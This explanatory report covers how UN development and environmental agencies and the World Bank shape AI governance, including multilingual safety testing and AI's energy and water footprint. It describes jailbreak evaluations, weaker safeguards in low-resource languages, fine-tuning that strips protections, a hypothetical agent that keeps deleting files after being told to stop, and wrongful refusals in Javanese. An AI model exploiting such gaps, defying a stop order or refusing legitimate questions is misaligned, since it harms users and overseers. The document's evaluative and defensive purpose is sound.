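# Development and environmental agencies in the global governance of artificial intelligence

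## The agencies, and where AI safety norms are made

Development agencies are public bodies that finance or support economic and social development in poorer countries. Environmental agencies are international bodies that assess, negotiate or administer environmental protection. Since the 1970s, both have done much of the daily work behind international agreements on the ozone layer, the climate, biological diversity and toxic chemicals by collecting scientific evidence, supporting negotiations and helping poorer countries carry out the agreements. Governments are now looking for common rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and several of these agencies have started their own AI programmes. Do agencies that exist to fight poverty and environmental damage have a role in making AI safe?

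Most AI safety rules are norms in a loose sense, meaning shared expectations about conduct. They range from voluntary pledges and technical standards to binding treaty rules. What an agency can do about them depends first on its mandate, the legal statement of its purposes and powers. Agencies differ considerably in their mandates and in who directs them.

### UN programmes, the World Bank and national aid agencies

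The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) dates from 1965, when the UN merged two older bodies for technical assistance and investment. Its task is to help countries end poverty and achieve sustainable development, according to UNDP's *Second Regular Session of the Executive Board 2025* (2025). It works in some 170 countries and territories, where it advises ministries, trains officials and runs projects that the government has agreed to, but it cannot oblige a government to do anything. The strategic plan for 2026 to 2029 that UNDP (2025) put to its board makes "digital and AI transformation" one of three "accelerators", lines of work meant to speed up all the others. UNDP offers governments advice on legislation and technical guidance on privacy and data protection, and promises to promote ways of powering digital infrastructure that do less environmental damage.

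The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is younger and less involved in individual projects. The UN General Assembly founded it in December 1972 through *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental cooperation* (1972). The Assembly told UNEP to keep the state of the world's environment under review, coordinate the environmental work of other UN bodies, advise intergovernmental bodies and involve scientists in this work. UNEP was also to monitor the additional costs that environmental programmes might impose on developing countries. It received a small secretariat and a fund of voluntary contributions, but no power to make rules.

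UNEP's council originally had 58 member governments. Under a reform that world leaders agreed in 2012, all 193 UN member states now belong to UNEP's governing body, the UN Environment Assembly, according to UNEP's history of the Assembly. The Assembly sets the global environmental agenda and gives policy guidance. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution, proposed by Kenya, on the environmental sustainability of AI systems.

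The World Bank is a bank owned by governments. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement* sets out the purposes of its original lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development: to help capital flow into productive uses, to guarantee or join in private loans, and to lend from its own resources where private money is not available on reasonable terms. The Bank must follow these purposes in all its decisions. Its *Who We Are* page now describes a broader mission of ending extreme poverty and boosting shared prosperity "on a livable planet". The Bank's members allow it to lend "on suitable conditions", and it can use those conditions to influence norms. For example, it might require a ministry that wants a loan for a digital identity system to put data protection rules in place before receiving the money.

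National aid agencies do similar work, each for a single government. Germany's GIZ specialises in technical cooperation, Japan's JICA combines grants, loans and training, and France's AFD is a development bank. Their mandates come from national law and politics, so their priorities can change after an election. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. An aid agency can start a pilot project in one country without waiting for a vote by the UN's 193 member states, but it represents only the government that funds it.

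### Funds, treaty secretariats and the IPCC

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began as a pilot programme inside the World Bank, and governments restructured it in 1994. It gives grants and cheap loans towards what GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) calls the "agreed incremental costs" of measures with a global environmental benefit. An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends to follow an international rule, beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a country was going to build a power station for $100 million and a low-emission design costs $130 million, the incremental cost is $30 million. GEF funding is for that extra cost, and the country and the GEF have to agree on the figure.

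The governments that belong to a treaty, such as the conventions on climate, biological diversity or mercury, set the priorities for GEF funding under that treaty and decide who is eligible. The GEF's Council then approves a programme of work that conforms to those decisions. The Council has 32 members, with 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The World Bank holds the money as trustee. Finally, an implementing agency prepares the project and sees it through. The original three implementing agencies were UNDP, UNEP and the World Bank. Implementing agencies carry out projects in countries on behalf of a treaty or fund whose rules others set, so they can have a great deal of practical influence in a country but almost none over those rules.

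The Green Climate Fund has the narrower purpose of helping developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a changing climate. It became fully operational in 2015. It serves the UN climate convention but is a legally independent institution based in South Korea (Climate Funds Update, 2026). Developed and developing countries each fill half of the 24 seats on its board, which decides by consensus, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Governance*.

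A treaty secretariat is the permanent staff of an agreement. The climate secretariat's duties are set out in Article 8 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which the annual climate conferences take place. It arranges the meetings where governments negotiate, including the agendas and documents. It also compiles and passes on the reports that governments submit, and helps developing countries prepare theirs if they ask. On its website, UNFCCC calls the secretariat the "impartial administrator" of the process.

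The UNFCCC's executive secretary, Simon Stiell, cannot order companies to run their data centres on renewable energy, but he can publicly urge them to. He did so in November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31*.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an assessment body that UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up in 1988. Its members are governments. Volunteer scientists read the published research on climate change and report what it shows and how certain it is. The IPCC does no research of its own and does not tell governments which policy to choose. It is separate from the climate secretariat, which runs the negotiations, and from the funds, which pay for projects, though people often call all three "the UN on climate".

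### ITU and UNESCO

Two other UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, often come up in discussions of AI, but neither is a development or environmental agency in the sense relevant here, even though both run projects in poorer countries. ITU began in 1865 with the telegraph. It now coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and governments and companies write technical standards for communication networks there. UNESCO works on education, science and culture, and in 2021 its member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI. ITU's mandate covers standards and UNESCO's covers ethics and science, so both can take up AI without stretching their purpose much.

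The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, which Turkey launched at COP31, is a voluntary commitment to reduce AI's environmental footprint and to use AI against climate change. It was an initiative of the Turkish presidency and ITU, with UNESCO taking part, according to Exame's *COP31 lança pacto por IA sustentável com adesão do Brasil* (2026). It could be mistaken for the climate secretariat's work because Stiell spoke at the event. ITU is also to provide technical standards for carrying out the pledge.

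### Two senses of AI safety

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems. People use the term in both a narrow and a broad sense, and switching between the two causes a good deal of confusion about who should be involved.

In the narrow sense of AI safety, the harm comes from misuse, accident or loss of control of advanced models. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or working on a biological weapon. An accident might happen when an employee asks an AI agent, a program that can act on a computer by itself, to clear out old files and it deletes the backups as well. If the agent carries on after she tells it to stop, she has lost control of it. The damage in this case would be brief and limited to one company, but researchers who use the narrow sense worry about the same kind of fault in a much more capable system with access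 to a laboratory or a power grid.

The broad sense includes all of this, as well as harm in everyday use and harm to the environment. For example, a farmer might ask the chatbot on her phone how much pesticide to mix. If she speaks a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech from which AI systems can learn, the chatbot could misinterpret her question and recommend a dose that ruins the crop. This could happen without misuse and with a model that is not especially powerful, and a laboratory test for dangerous capabilities would not detect the problem. UNDP's *AI for Sustainable Development* describes a programme on "AI trust and safety" aimed at this sort of case. The programme focuses on safety measures that fit local conditions and on preventing AI from unintentionally excluding people.

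Environmental harm fits a little awkwardly even within the broad sense of AI safety. In February 2025 Golestan Sally Radwan, UNEP's chief digital officer, told UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe, about the harm from mining minerals for computer hardware, building and running data centres, using electricity and cooling water, and discarding electronic equipment. But she wanted "sustainable AI" to have a place in the global discussion much like that of AI security and AI ethics, which makes it a topic related to safety rather than part of it. Counting a data centre's water use as a safety matter is a choice of definition, and someone who works on loss of control may well choose differently.

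### Where the norms come from

AI safety norms come from more than one body, and many of the most detailed begin inside companies. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what precautions they will take if they find them. The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them.

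AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, though not all go by that name. Britain founded one of the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Several institutes cooperate in a network to develop common testing methods.

Technical forums are bodies where people work out methods for testing, measuring or standardising AI systems. Some are institutes, and others are standards committees, which turn these methods into documents that any company can follow. The international organisations ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, and in the European Union, CEN and CENELEC write the standards that go with EU law.

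Legislatures make the norms that carry penalties. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. South Korea and California, among others, also have AI laws.

Governments and companies make political promises at the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, a group of companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in 2025, UNEP launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI with France and ITU, as Radwan told UNRIC.

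All UN member states have a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments compare their approaches there, with companies, academics and civil society present, and hear the findings of the UN AI panel, a group of 40 experts. The UN says that neither body regulates or enforces anything. The panel's remit excludes military AI.

A norm can pass through several of these places before it becomes law. For example, a safety institute devises a test for whether a model helps with hacking. Companies put the test into their frameworks because customers ask about it, and a committee writes it up as a standard. Some years later a parliament votes to require the standard, long after the institute chose what to test for.

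### Four ways to shape a norm

An agency that cannot make a rule can still influence its content and whether anyone follows it. This section looks at four functions, which the agencies' mandates cover unevenly.

An agency's earliest role in the making of a rule is to supply evidence. It finds out what harm a technology does, to whom and under what conditions, and reports the results to the people who write the rules. This is the IPCC's whole job, while the World Bank does it alongside lending. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* examines how firms and governments in developing economies already use AI, what holds them back and how they could manage the risks.

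Funding for compliance becomes relevant when there is a rule that some countries cannot afford to follow. The GEF's incremental cost test is one way to decide how much to pay. Applied to AI, the payment might cover an independent laboratory's check of a diagnostic system before public hospitals use it, but not the system itself, which the health ministry would buy anyway. The calculation requires a rule, because otherwise no one can tell which costs are extra.

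Capacity building provides the training, equipment, legal help and funds that let a country regulate or use a technology itself. A ministry needs staff who can interpret a test's results as well as money for the test. UNDP starts with an "AI Landscape Assessment", which examines how the government enables AI, how it uses AI, and how the country handles ethical questions. The findings can inform a national strategy. UNDP also trains policymakers and legal experts in the responsible use of AI. Each government decides whether to adopt stricter or looser rules.

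Measuring and reporting is close to supplying evidence, but it covers what a particular government or company did last year rather than what a technology does in general. The work has three steps. The parties agree on what to count and how, each of them counts and reports, and somebody collects the reports so that others can compare them. The climate secretariat collects the reports and helps poorer countries with the counting if they ask. AI's environmental footprint is the electricity, emissions, water, land, minerals and waste attributable to a system or a data centre. Radwan said in early 2025 that the first step was still missing for this footprint, with no agreement on what to measure, how to measure it, or what level of impact would be acceptable.

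## What development agencies know about AI risks in poorer countries

UNDP and the World Bank see what happens when a ministry uses an AI model to check benefit claims or a nurse asks one about a patient. They do not normally test models before release. A model can pass its developer's tests and still fail in use because the users speak another language, the records are incomplete or nobody is responsible for handling complaints.

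UNDP collects much of its evidence through its AI trust and safety programme. Internet companies use "trust and safety" to mean protecting their users from fraud, abuse and harmful content. In *Closing the AI equity gap*, written for UNDP, Massally and Louie (2024) argued that this work was too reactive and that developing countries needed measures that anticipate harm. UNDP launched the programme in early 2025 and heard from practitioners in 60 countries, according to its *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme*. Practitioners' accounts are good for finding problems that no test designer had thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how often those problems occur.

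### How a safeguard fails in Swahili

Suppose a teenager in Tanzania asks a chatbot, in Swahili, how to hide self-harm from her family. The developer has trained the model to withhold such advice and point the user to help, but mainly with English examples. Some of this training carries over to other languages because the model has learned to connect words with similar meanings, but not all of it does.

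The model may therefore be able to answer the question but still not treat it as dangerous. It then gives the teenager the advice, perhaps after a sentence of warning. A model that handles Swahili less well might instead give a wrong or nonsensical answer.

The failure can then go unnoticed, because the teenager cannot compare her answer with the one an English speaker would have received. To complain, she would need an office that takes complaints about AI, and many countries have not chosen one. According to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026), the agency's safety work in Rwanda showed that institutions needed to coordinate more clearly on AI risks and on whom to alert. Without a complaint, the developer may never learn that the safeguard failed.

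When researchers asked ChatGPT about concealing self-harm in four languages, the question quickly triggered its safeguards in English and Chinese, but the answers in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe (Taipei Times, 2025). The study came out in 2024, and the large developers have worked on these gaps since then. It shows that the failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the failure is now.

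AI systems can also wrongly refuse legitimate questions in low-resource languages. Lucas (2026), in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, gives the example of a student who asks in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. The system declines to help, although it gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer to the same question. Lucas calls this combination of weaker protection and poorer service a "Dual Curse". Low-resource languages can have many speakers, and Javanese has about 83 million.

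### Measurements behind the claims about language

UNDP took up the language problem with South Korea's AI safety institute in February 2026. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Building Safer AI for All Languages* that AI systems tend to be slower in low-resource languages than in English, respond less well to safeguards, are harder to evaluate with standard tests and cost up to five times as much. The article is short and written for a general audience, and it does not state which languages, models or prices the factor of five is based on. Most of the claims have some support elsewhere.

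The higher cost and slower answers both result from how language models split text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. Developers usually charge by the token, and studies have found that low-resource languages need more tokens than English for the same content, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*. *AI Has a Language Problem*, from the policy institute CEPA, describes the same "token tax". If a message takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, at the same price per token, the user pays three times as much and waits longer because the model has more to process. For the cost to be five times as high, the message would have to take 500 tokens. That is plausible for some languages, but a ministry should count the tokens in its own language before using that figure in a budget.

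Speakers of these languages often pay more for a worse answer, which Song and colleagues call a "double tax". Migrasia, one of the 17 organisations and teams that UNDP supports through its trust and safety programme, has studied how this affects migrants who depend on translation tools. Song and colleagues report that Migrasia links unreliable output to more exploitation of workers.

The best evidence on safeguards comes from the AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by institutes and government offices from nine members of the institutes' international network, including Kenya. Singapore led the work. The testers evaluated Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone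 can download their trained parameters.

The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts by machine or by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. A third language model graded the responses, then people graded them too, and the people's judgement counted where the two disagreed. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm.

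Human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the gap. The English responses on privacy were worse than those in several other languages.

The gap was much larger for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. A Kenyan ministry might gain more safety by choosing the safer model than by waiting for all models to improve, but the institutes published the results without saying which model was which.

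Vij and colleagues also found good evidence that evaluation is harder outside English. The grading model disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the response began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grading model accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The human grader rejected the response because it mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

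Some responses were too confused to grade for safety. When a model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent, it wrote a barely comprehensible life story and then switched to English to discuss where an American actress was born.

The exact figures should be treated with caution because results came from one run per language, most languages had few graders, and some translated prompts made little sense in their new setting. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse. The institutes picked languages that their own people spoke fluently. They did not test Lingala, Quechua or Nepali, which Song and colleagues give as examples of languages in which systems accept questions but still need improvement.

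Song and colleagues say that systematic safety testing is not yet possible for most low-resource languages. Until a model can recognise the script, understand the request and follow instructions, a tester cannot tell a refusal from a misunderstanding. UNDP has a practical advantage here because it supports "Local Language Accelerators" in countries such as Mexico, Namibia and Serbia. In these projects, speakers decide who owns the language data and who shares in the revenue. Participants could also write test prompts that fit local life instead of translating English ones, an approach Vij and colleagues recommend.

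### AI that no one decided to buy

UNDP's other main source of safety evidence is its work inside government offices. Its report *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) draws on workshops, meetings and visits in 11 countries and territories that took part in the trust and safety programme. Its central finding is that many of the most important decisions about AI are made outside AI policy, in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates, and by civil servants who choose how to use AI without guidance or an approval process.

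A software update can bring AI into an office that never chose it. For example, a supplier might add a feature that summarises long files to a document system that a ministry has used for ten years. A case officer then reads the summary of a disability claim instead of the claim itself, and the summary leaves out a medical letter. The ministry has no AI project to review, and it signed the contract before the feature existed.

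Unapproved use of AI by officials, often called "shadow AI", is even harder to see. An official with a backlog of letters might paste them into a free chatbot on her phone. The British policy forum Wilton Park discussed the problem at a meeting in May 2026, and its *Harnessing AI* (2026) concludes that every decision made with AI needs a clearly accountable human owner. The participants also thought that in overstretched public services, the risk of doing without AI was comparable to that of using it. A ban on chatbots could therefore also do harm, and the official with the backlog might ignore it.

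Findings from these 11 places may not generalise. UNDP chose not to rank the countries, and they were already working with its programme, so they are probably more interested in AI safety than most. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) uses a larger set of evidence, 26 national assessments, but it has a similar bias because UNDP carried them out where governments asked for them and its own priorities allowed. The *2026 Implementation Snapshot* (2026), by UNDP and Germany's development ministry (BMZ), includes a German programme's report that it trained more than 256,000 people in Africa and Asia, but this count does not show how the trainees use AI at work.

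For its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank sent a survey to authorities in 129 economies, and 60 completed at least part of it. Among the 24 low- and lower-middle-income respondents, about 43%, or only about ten governments, said that a lack of policies, frameworks or standards limited their use of AI.

These studies can show that a rule leaves some AI unchecked, though they can't measure how much shadow AI there is. If AI reaches even a few ministries through software updates, a law that requires a safety check before each new purchase won't cover it.

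### Procurement as a safety control

In Trinidad and Tobago, participants in UNDP's study identified procurement as a way to control AI before any AI law exists. A government can put requirements into a contract whenever it buys something. In a companion paper of September 2026, UNDP reports that officials there have begun to see procurement as a chance to ask suppliers harder questions before signing a contract. It also warns that adding accountability is much harder once a system is part of how a government makes decisions.

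A World Bank case shows what such a contract could change. A government used an AI system to decide who was entitled to subsidised food grain. The system rejected a 67-year-old widow because it mistook her late husband, a street vendor, for a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of wrongful exclusions.

With a testing clause, the ministry could have checked the system before accepting it. The ministry would give the supplier a sample of local records for which officials already know the right answers, including many shared and misspelled names, and set a maximum error rate. It also matters which kind of error the ministry limits. The World Health Organization's benchmark for AI that screens for tuberculosis gives priority to finding people who are ill, even if that means more false alarms. A food programme might likewise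 decide that rejecting a hungry widow is worse than feeding a restaurant owner. The clause should require another test after each major update because, as the World Bank notes, two consecutive versions of a generative model can answer the same question differently.

An audit clause makes it possible to find out why the system rejected someone. The supplier must record each decision, the data behind it and any change an official made, store these records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and let an independent auditor examine them. In the widow's case, an auditor could have seen the false match in the record. Without such a clause, a private supplier may be free to keep its code and data closed.

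An incident-reporting clause would require the supplier to tell the ministry about a serious fault by a deadline, even if another customer had found it. The contract could also require the supplier to suspend the automated decisions until it fixed the fault. The ministry would need a fallback, such as officials who can process claims by hand. The widow would also need a right of appeal, which the ministry itself would have to provide.

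A government's threat to end a contract is not very convincing if the supplier holds years of its records in a format that no other system can read. The World Bank therefore recommends that contracts give the government ownership of its data and of the system's accumulated settings, in formats that can be moved to another system, and that governments keep the right to invite new bids.

Public purchasing accounts for 15 to 22% of GDP in many developing countries, according to the World Bank, so suppliers have a reason to meet common requirements. A small island state has less bargaining power on its own. GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* argues that a state cannot simultaneously let citizens contest automated decisions, avoid depending on a foreign supplier, and be able to inspect and modify its own systems. That may be too strict, since a contract can secure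 some of each. But a supplier can easily refuse to open its model to a state with 100,000 citizens. The World Bank suggests that governments jointly commit to buying systems that meet shared standards, much as the vaccine alliance GAVI combines demand from many poorer countries.

Some people doubt that longer contracts make anyone safer. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, concludes that procurement in the aid sector "is becoming heavier, not smarter nor safer". A ministry can require a test report that nobody reads. UNDP's account from Trinidad and Tobago does not settle the question, because it records what participants thought would work and reports no measured drop in failures.

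Procurement also doesn't cover some of the AI that UNDP found. A contract can deal with updates by requiring the supplier to announce new AI features and let the ministry switch them off, but it has no effect on an official who uses a free chatbot. The World Bank also warns that free or cheap trials and donor-funded packages can make a system hard to replace before the formal purchase begins. An aid agency that funds a pilot should therefore ask for testing, audit and exit terms from the start, or it may weaken the control that UNDP recommends.

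### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions and only later try to advance the technology itself. Most countries would not need to train a large model. Gaurav Nayyar, the director of the *World Development Report 2026*, said in the UN's *World Bank / World Development Report* that adopting tools is not enough because AI learns from data, which must reflect local conditions and languages.

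Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). One reason, Nayyar told The National (2026), is that many more people in developing countries do manual work. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries.

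The job figures help to explain why a poorer country's government might hurry to adopt AI, though they do not measure safety. Such a country has comparatively few jobs to lose to AI and a shortage of doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers. The Bank encourages rapid adoption but also asks for precautions, a tension that comes with its work of promoting development. In its chapter on regulation, it argues that safeguards should be in place from the start because harm from AI can spread quickly while the benefits take time.

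The World Bank recommends that countries with little regulatory capacity start with existing laws and voluntary industry standards. The Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 under a 2012 cybercrime law because people were using it to make sexual images without consent. It lifted the ban five days later, after the developer, xAI, added safeguards. Kenya's data protection commissioner also relied on existing law in 2023 to suspend Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises. Voluntary standards are useful because they turn a word like "fairness" into something a company can test. But the Bank considers them insufficient because companies have little commercial reason to prevent some harms. It wants governments to make critical standards binding where rights or public safety are at stake.

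Following the advice to adapt AI can make it less safe. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of data, such as health leaflets in a local language. The Bank warns that fine-tuning can undo a model's built-in protections. A health ministry that fine-tunes a downloaded model to answer questions about malaria in the local language could end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The ministry would need to test the adapted model again in that language, rather than rely on the original developer's results.

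The Bank acknowledges that little is known about the effects of such projects. It cites a review by Sautmann and Weinert that found 9,762 studies of digital health tools using AI. Only 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and 17 of those gave causal evidence on health, quality of care or efficiency. So even in everyday health care, where development agencies have long experience, they mostly cannot say whether a given AI tool does more good than harm. The Bank wants international institutions and donors to fund more evaluations that compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who do not.

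UNDP worries more about who will miss out. Its December 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*, argues that countries enter the AI era from very different positions and that the gap between them may grow unless governments act, according to a summary by Werner (2025), *UNDP Warns AI Could Widen Global Inequality Without Urgent Policy Action*. UNDP wants countries to cooperate on standards, safety and open models so that AI becomes a shared public good, according to the Daily Tribune's *UNDP: AI may widen inequality* (2026). This argument supports sharing safety work fairly but does not measure the harm that AI has done.

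Samoa Observer's *UNDP warns that AI could widen inequalities* describes a workshop on AI trust and safety that Samoa's government held with UNDP, where participants asked how the country could keep ownership of its digital technologies. According to UNDP, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Lower use limits the damage for now, but faults may also stay hidden for longer because fewer people encounter them.

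### Where this knowledge stops

Development work, such as years spent reviewing benefit systems in the Caribbean, does not teach officials how to evaluate frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Testing whether these models can help with weapons or hacking takes specialists in those subjects, close access to the models and a secure way to handle dangerous answers.

The agencies' knowledge is most useful for dealing with accidents in everyday use. Safety researchers can learn from them that a system may fail because people share a surname, an update goes unnoticed or users have nowhere to send a complaint. The researchers can then test for these problems, and a standards committee can write requirements that a small ministry can check.

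The agencies can help with one part of the misuse problem, which is testing AI safeguards in languages other than English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and advanced hacking. The Forum warns that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages or when a prompt mixes languages. Attackers can use translation software for languages they don't speak, so poor safeguards in Javanese can endanger people outside Indonesia. UNDP's local partners could help evaluators find fluent speakers who can tell whether an answer makes sense, but evaluators would still need a virologist to judge whether an answer about a virus was dangerous.

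The agencies have little to add on loss of control. A ministry can require records of what an AI agent does and a way to switch it off, and both are sensible terms for any contract. But it cannot learn from its experience with suppliers whether a highly capable model would try to get around these controls.

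## Measuring and disclosing the environmental footprint of AI

Environmental bodies have done more to write norms for AI's use of electricity and water than for any of its other effects. They had produced little by early 2025, when Radwan complained that nobody had agreed on what to measure. By the end of 2026, an ITU committee had published a measurement standard, the UN Environment Assembly had adopted a resolution, the UN Secretary-General had asked AI companies to disclose their footprints, and the COP31 climate conference had produced a pledge. Companies do not have to follow any of these. Much of the argument over these norms concerns accounting, because two companies can follow accepted rules and still report very different emissions for identical buildings.

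### From megawatts to tonnes and litres

Suppose the computers in a data centre draw a constant 100 megawatts (MW) for a year. The site also uses electricity for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its power supply. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing the site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers. A result of 1.2 means the site uses 20% more electricity than its computers do, so this site would draw an average of 120 MW.

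The site's carbon footprint is its electricity use multiplied by the local grid's emissions per unit of electricity. In this example, the grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the cooling system consumes 1.8 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) that the computers use.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computers | 100 MW × 8,760 hours | 876,000 MWh |
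| Electricity for the whole site | 876,000 MWh × 1.2 | about 1.05 million MWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.05 million MWh × 0.4 tonnes | about 420,000 tonnes |
| Water for cooling | 876 million kWh × 1.8 litres | about 1.6 billion litres |

The choice of grid affects emissions far more than the overhead does. Lowering the overhead factor from 1.2 to 1.1 saves about 35,000 tonnes a year, while building the same data centre on a grid that emits 0.05 tonnes per MWh saves nearly 370,000. Cooling systems that evaporate less water often need more electricity, so a company that publishes only its water use or only its electricity use can make this trade-off look like a pure gain. The figure of 1.6 billion litres also excludes the water that power stations consume to generate the electricity.

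Outsiders rarely have the data needed to calculate a data centre's footprint. A planning application might list a 100 MW grid connection, but if the computers draw only 60 MW on average, the footprint is 40% smaller than an estimate based on the connection's full capacity. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of existing methods, found that indirect estimates of energy use are common and that the stages of an AI system's life are measured inconsistently. Even an operator with accurate meters has to decide how much of the total to attribute to AI if the same building also stores photographs and processes a bank's payments.

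Forecasts often do not separate AI from other computing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, as much as 900 data centres like the one in the example. That figure includes work on email, video and banking. Discover Magazine (2026), citing the IEA, attributes 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 to AI alone, but that is the share for all data centres. Using 945 TWh as AI's footprint therefore overstates it, though nobody outside the companies can say exactly by how much.

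### How reported emissions can fall to zero

A company can calculate the emissions from its electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, which gives 420,000 tonnes in the example. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has bought through contracts or certificates.

A wind farm can receive a renewable energy certificate for each MWh it produces and sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The data centre's operator could buy about 1.05 million certificates a year, one for each MWh it uses, and report market-based emissions of zero while still drawing the same electricity from the same grid. At $3 per certificate, this would cost around $3.2 million a year.

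The renewable energy certificates a company buys for a data centre might come from a solar farm in another region, which produces nothing at night while gas plants keep the data centre running. The purchase reduces emissions only if it leads someone to build a plant that they would not have built otherwise. A ten-year contract that helps a developer borrow money for a new wind farm may well do so, but a certificate from a dam that has been running since the 1970s probably doesn't. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, asks companies to report their emissions from electricity both with and without these purchases counted, so readers can often find the larger number behind a claim of "100% renewable" power.

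Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Green Screen Coalition, which brings together digital rights and climate groups, called for more credible emissions accounting instead of energy offsets. *'Use AI within planetary bounds'* (Conde, 2025) reports that more than 120 civil society groups supported the coalition's statement. The coalition criticised Amazon and Meta for claiming to use only renewable energy while making arrangements that let them keep burning fossil fuels.

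A company's figures also depend on which buildings and suppliers it includes. Carbon Market Watch and the NewClimate Institute, two groups that assess corporate climate claims, found that subcontractors supply about half of the computing capacity in five large technology companies' data centres, and that the companies often leave out the subcontractors' emissions. The companies also often omit equipment manufacturing, which makes up at least a third of the footprint, according to Trend's *Uhlíková neutralita technologických firiem je po nástupe AI otázna*. If that share held for the example, manufacturing would add at least 210,000 tonnes to the 420,000.

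Targets can mislead in a similar way. Amazon aims to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per unit) by 65% between 2019 and 2030, according to The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026). If its electricity use tripled over that period, Amazon could meet the target and still emit 5% more from electricity than in 2019.

### What national inventories do better

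Governments have reported their greenhouse gas emissions under the UN climate treaty since the 1990s. They use common methods written by the IPCC. The basic calculation, which is the same for a data centre, multiplies an amount of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the emissions per unit. Industrialised countries submit an inventory every year. Under the Paris Agreement, developing countries also report, normally every two years, with more freedom for the poorest countries and small islands.

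Experts from other countries then review the reports. They might ask why a government used a low emission factor for its coal, or why a cement plant has disappeared from the figures. When a government improves its method, it also recalculates earlier years, so that a change of method doesn't look like a fall in emissions. The reviewers cannot fine anyone, and the system works only for countries that take part. President Trump has withdrawn the United States, home to many of the largest data centres, from the UN climate process.

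In an inventory, the example data centre's 420,000 tonnes appear under the power stations that burned the fuel, and certificates do not reduce that figure. But the inventory does not show that these emissions are connected to AI, and emissions from making the chips appear in the inventory of whichever country has the factory. A company's report identifies the user of the electricity, but certificates can reduce the reported emissions to zero.

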